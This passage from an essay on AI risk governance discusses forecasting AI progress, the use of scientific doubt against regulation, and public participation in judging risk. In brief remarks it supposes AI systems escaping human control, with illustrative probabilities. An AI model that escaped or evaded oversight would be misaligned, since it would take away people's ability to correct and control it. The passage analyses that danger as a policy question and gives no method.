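This rule lets anyone block a project by imagining a big enough disaster, so somebody has to decide which disasters are plausible enough to include. The 10 for the harm of a year's delay is also a judgment, and a patient waiting for a drug that the model might help discover would put it much higher.

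Wynne suggests two ways to prepare for surprises that nobody can specify. The first is to notice when surprises are more likely, for example when companies rush to make money from immature science, and to ask why the speed is necessary. This is a good question for AI companies. The second is to support a variety of innovations, so that people have alternatives if one turns out to be harmful.

Variety is less helpful against loss of control. If five AI designs each had an independent 2% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one would escape would be about 9.6%. The alternatives would have to include ways to meet the same needs without such powerful systems.

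### Who underestimated AI?

Benjamin Todd compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd co-founded the careers website 80,000 Hours and is part of the AI safety community. He found that superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. It would have been fairly accurate to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take between six and 18 months.

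| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: three hours by the end of 2026 | Three hours by April 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
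| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, though the solution still awaited formal validation when Todd wrote |

This is decent evidence for leaving forecasts of AI's abilities to people who know the technology. A randomly chosen panel would probably have made the forecasts worse. This is also a practical problem for citizens' panels, whose members may plan for much weaker systems than the ones they will get. Organisers could give them a range of forecasts and bring them back when the forecasts change.

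The results don't show that company leaders are good judges of danger. These leaders know about models that outsiders haven't seen, and they partly control how fast the work goes. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will also look wise during 18 months of rapid progress. Todd scored forecasts of things like test results and revenue, and a forecast about FrontierMath can be checked within months. Nobody can build up that kind of record for predicting human extinction.

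Forecasters' record on AI's wider effects is mixed. Most, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far. But Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with an excellent record on AI's technical progress have done worse on politics, economics and culture, which will increasingly determine how AI turns out. Human experts may also lose their advantage on technical questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, though nobody yet knows how well this carries over to unusual ones.

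Even a perfect forecast would not settle the hardest decision, which is whether to expose people to the risk. Suppose everyone agreed that a model had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a good chance of curing several diseases. A patient may accept a 2% chance of dying in an operation, but good odds don't entitle a surgeon to impose that risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Neither superforecasters nor company leaders have special authority to decide what risks other people should run. Members of the public can object to being put in danger even if they badly underestimated FrontierMath scores.

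### Do critics of experts help opponents of regulation?

STS scholars have spent decades pointing out the uncertainty in scientific claims, and so have companies that wanted to avoid regulation. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". The industry only had to persuade people that scientists still disagreed, rather than prove that cigarettes were safe.

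Bruno Latour, a founder of science studies, worried that his field had made this easier. *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?* (Latour, 2004) quotes advice on global warming from the Republican strategist Frank Luntz. Luntz acknowledged that the scientific debate was closing against his side, and told Republicans to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". Latour had also made it a primary issue in his own work. He wrote that conspiracy theorists had distorted the critics' arguments, but that "these are our weapons nonetheless".

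The tobacco memo, which was written before most of the STS work on risk, suggests that Latour gave his field too much credit. Luntz could have learned that doubt delays laws without reading Latour. But Latour's worry has some basis. In 2005 the sociologist of science Steve Fuller testified in a Pennsylvania court, on the losing side, for a school board that wanted pupils to hear about intelligent design as an alternative to evolution.

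Latour wanted critics to protect well-supported findings as well as expose weak ones, but he did not ask them to go back to trusting experts. He said the aim had never been to get away from facts "but closer to them".

Stirling adds that a single official answer is the easiest kind to manipulate, because an interested party only has to influence the assumptions behind it. He wants advisers to set out their disagreements and the reasons for them. His example is the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, which publishes its members' differing views and still makes a decision. He also argues that doubting one technology doesn't make someone against science.

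Luntz would have had little objection to Stirling's proposal if it meant printing every opinion side by side. Readers also need to know how many specialists hold each view and what evidence they have. But STS scholars and lobbyists usually want opposite responses to the same uncertainty. Luntz used uncertainty to argue for delaying rules, while the first of the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* is that governments should acknowledge ignorance and respond to it. Whether doubt helps the industry depends on who has to prove their case before the work goes ahead.

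Opponents of AI companies could easily get this wrong. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) use STS ideas to compare three texts, one each from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute. They criticise MIRI's text for treating disaster as almost inevitable and Andreessen's for rejecting regulation. But if critics persuade lawmakers that loss of control is mere speculation, Andreessen's side will benefit first, even though many of those critics want stricter rules on AI's present harms.

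It would be unfair to compare everyone who doubts the danger to Luntz, though. He advised people to resist a conclusion that most scientists had reached, whereas AI researchers have reached no such agreement. In surveys, their typical estimates of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome have been around 5% or 10%.

### Three tasks

The objection that nobody has experienced the danger is strongest when the task is to estimate that danger. Stirling and colleagues favour participation but accept that the public has much less scope to help calculate probabilities. A new technology has no long record of accidents, so analysts have to ask specialists for their opinions, using formal methods to make vague answers precise. In theory they could ask other people too, and might discover that two people who call a danger "negligible" mean very different things. Stirling and colleagues know of no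 case where anyone has tried asking non-specialists in this way.

Stirling and his colleagues consider public involvement essential when choosing which dangers of a new technology to study. People have to say what they want to protect before an analyst can decide what to measure. They should also discuss whether they need the technology at all. The company Oxitec met immediate opposition when it proposed releasing genetically engineered mosquitoes in the Florida Keys. Stirling and his colleagues attribute this opposition to a failure to involve residents early enough. Specialists still have to suggest dangers that nobody else would think of, as Molina and Rowland did, so specialists and the public should draw up the list of dangers together.

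The third task is deciding how much risk to accept. People's democratic claim to take part doesn't depend on what they know, and it is stronger when the harm is irreversible, because nobody can compensate them afterwards. As with the proposed citizens' assemblies, a legislature could set a limit and leave specialists to judge whether a model meets it. Citizens don't need to see instructions for making a virus to say what chance of an epidemic they would tolerate.

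The tasks overlap in practice. A European Commission Expert Group on Science and Governance, which Wynne chaired, listed value judgments inside apparently technical estimates, including how much weight to give future generations. An analyst who counts only people alive today would put the loss from extinction at about eight billion lives, while one who also counts everyone who might otherwise be born would get a far larger number. Analysts can do both calculations, but they have no special authority to choose between them.

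A legislature would also have to say what happens if nobody can tell whether a model meets the limit. It could make the company wait for better evidence, or let it go ahead until someone shows that the danger is too high. Making the company wait seems safer if the danger might be irreversible, though it could keep useful models from people who need them. Most of the people exposed would have no vote in that legislature, since an AI that escaped control could affect people in every country. Consulting them all would also be expensive. Stirling and his colleagues expect high consultation costs even for genetically altered mosquitoes that could spread across sub-Saharan Africa, because so many different people would have a stake in the decision.
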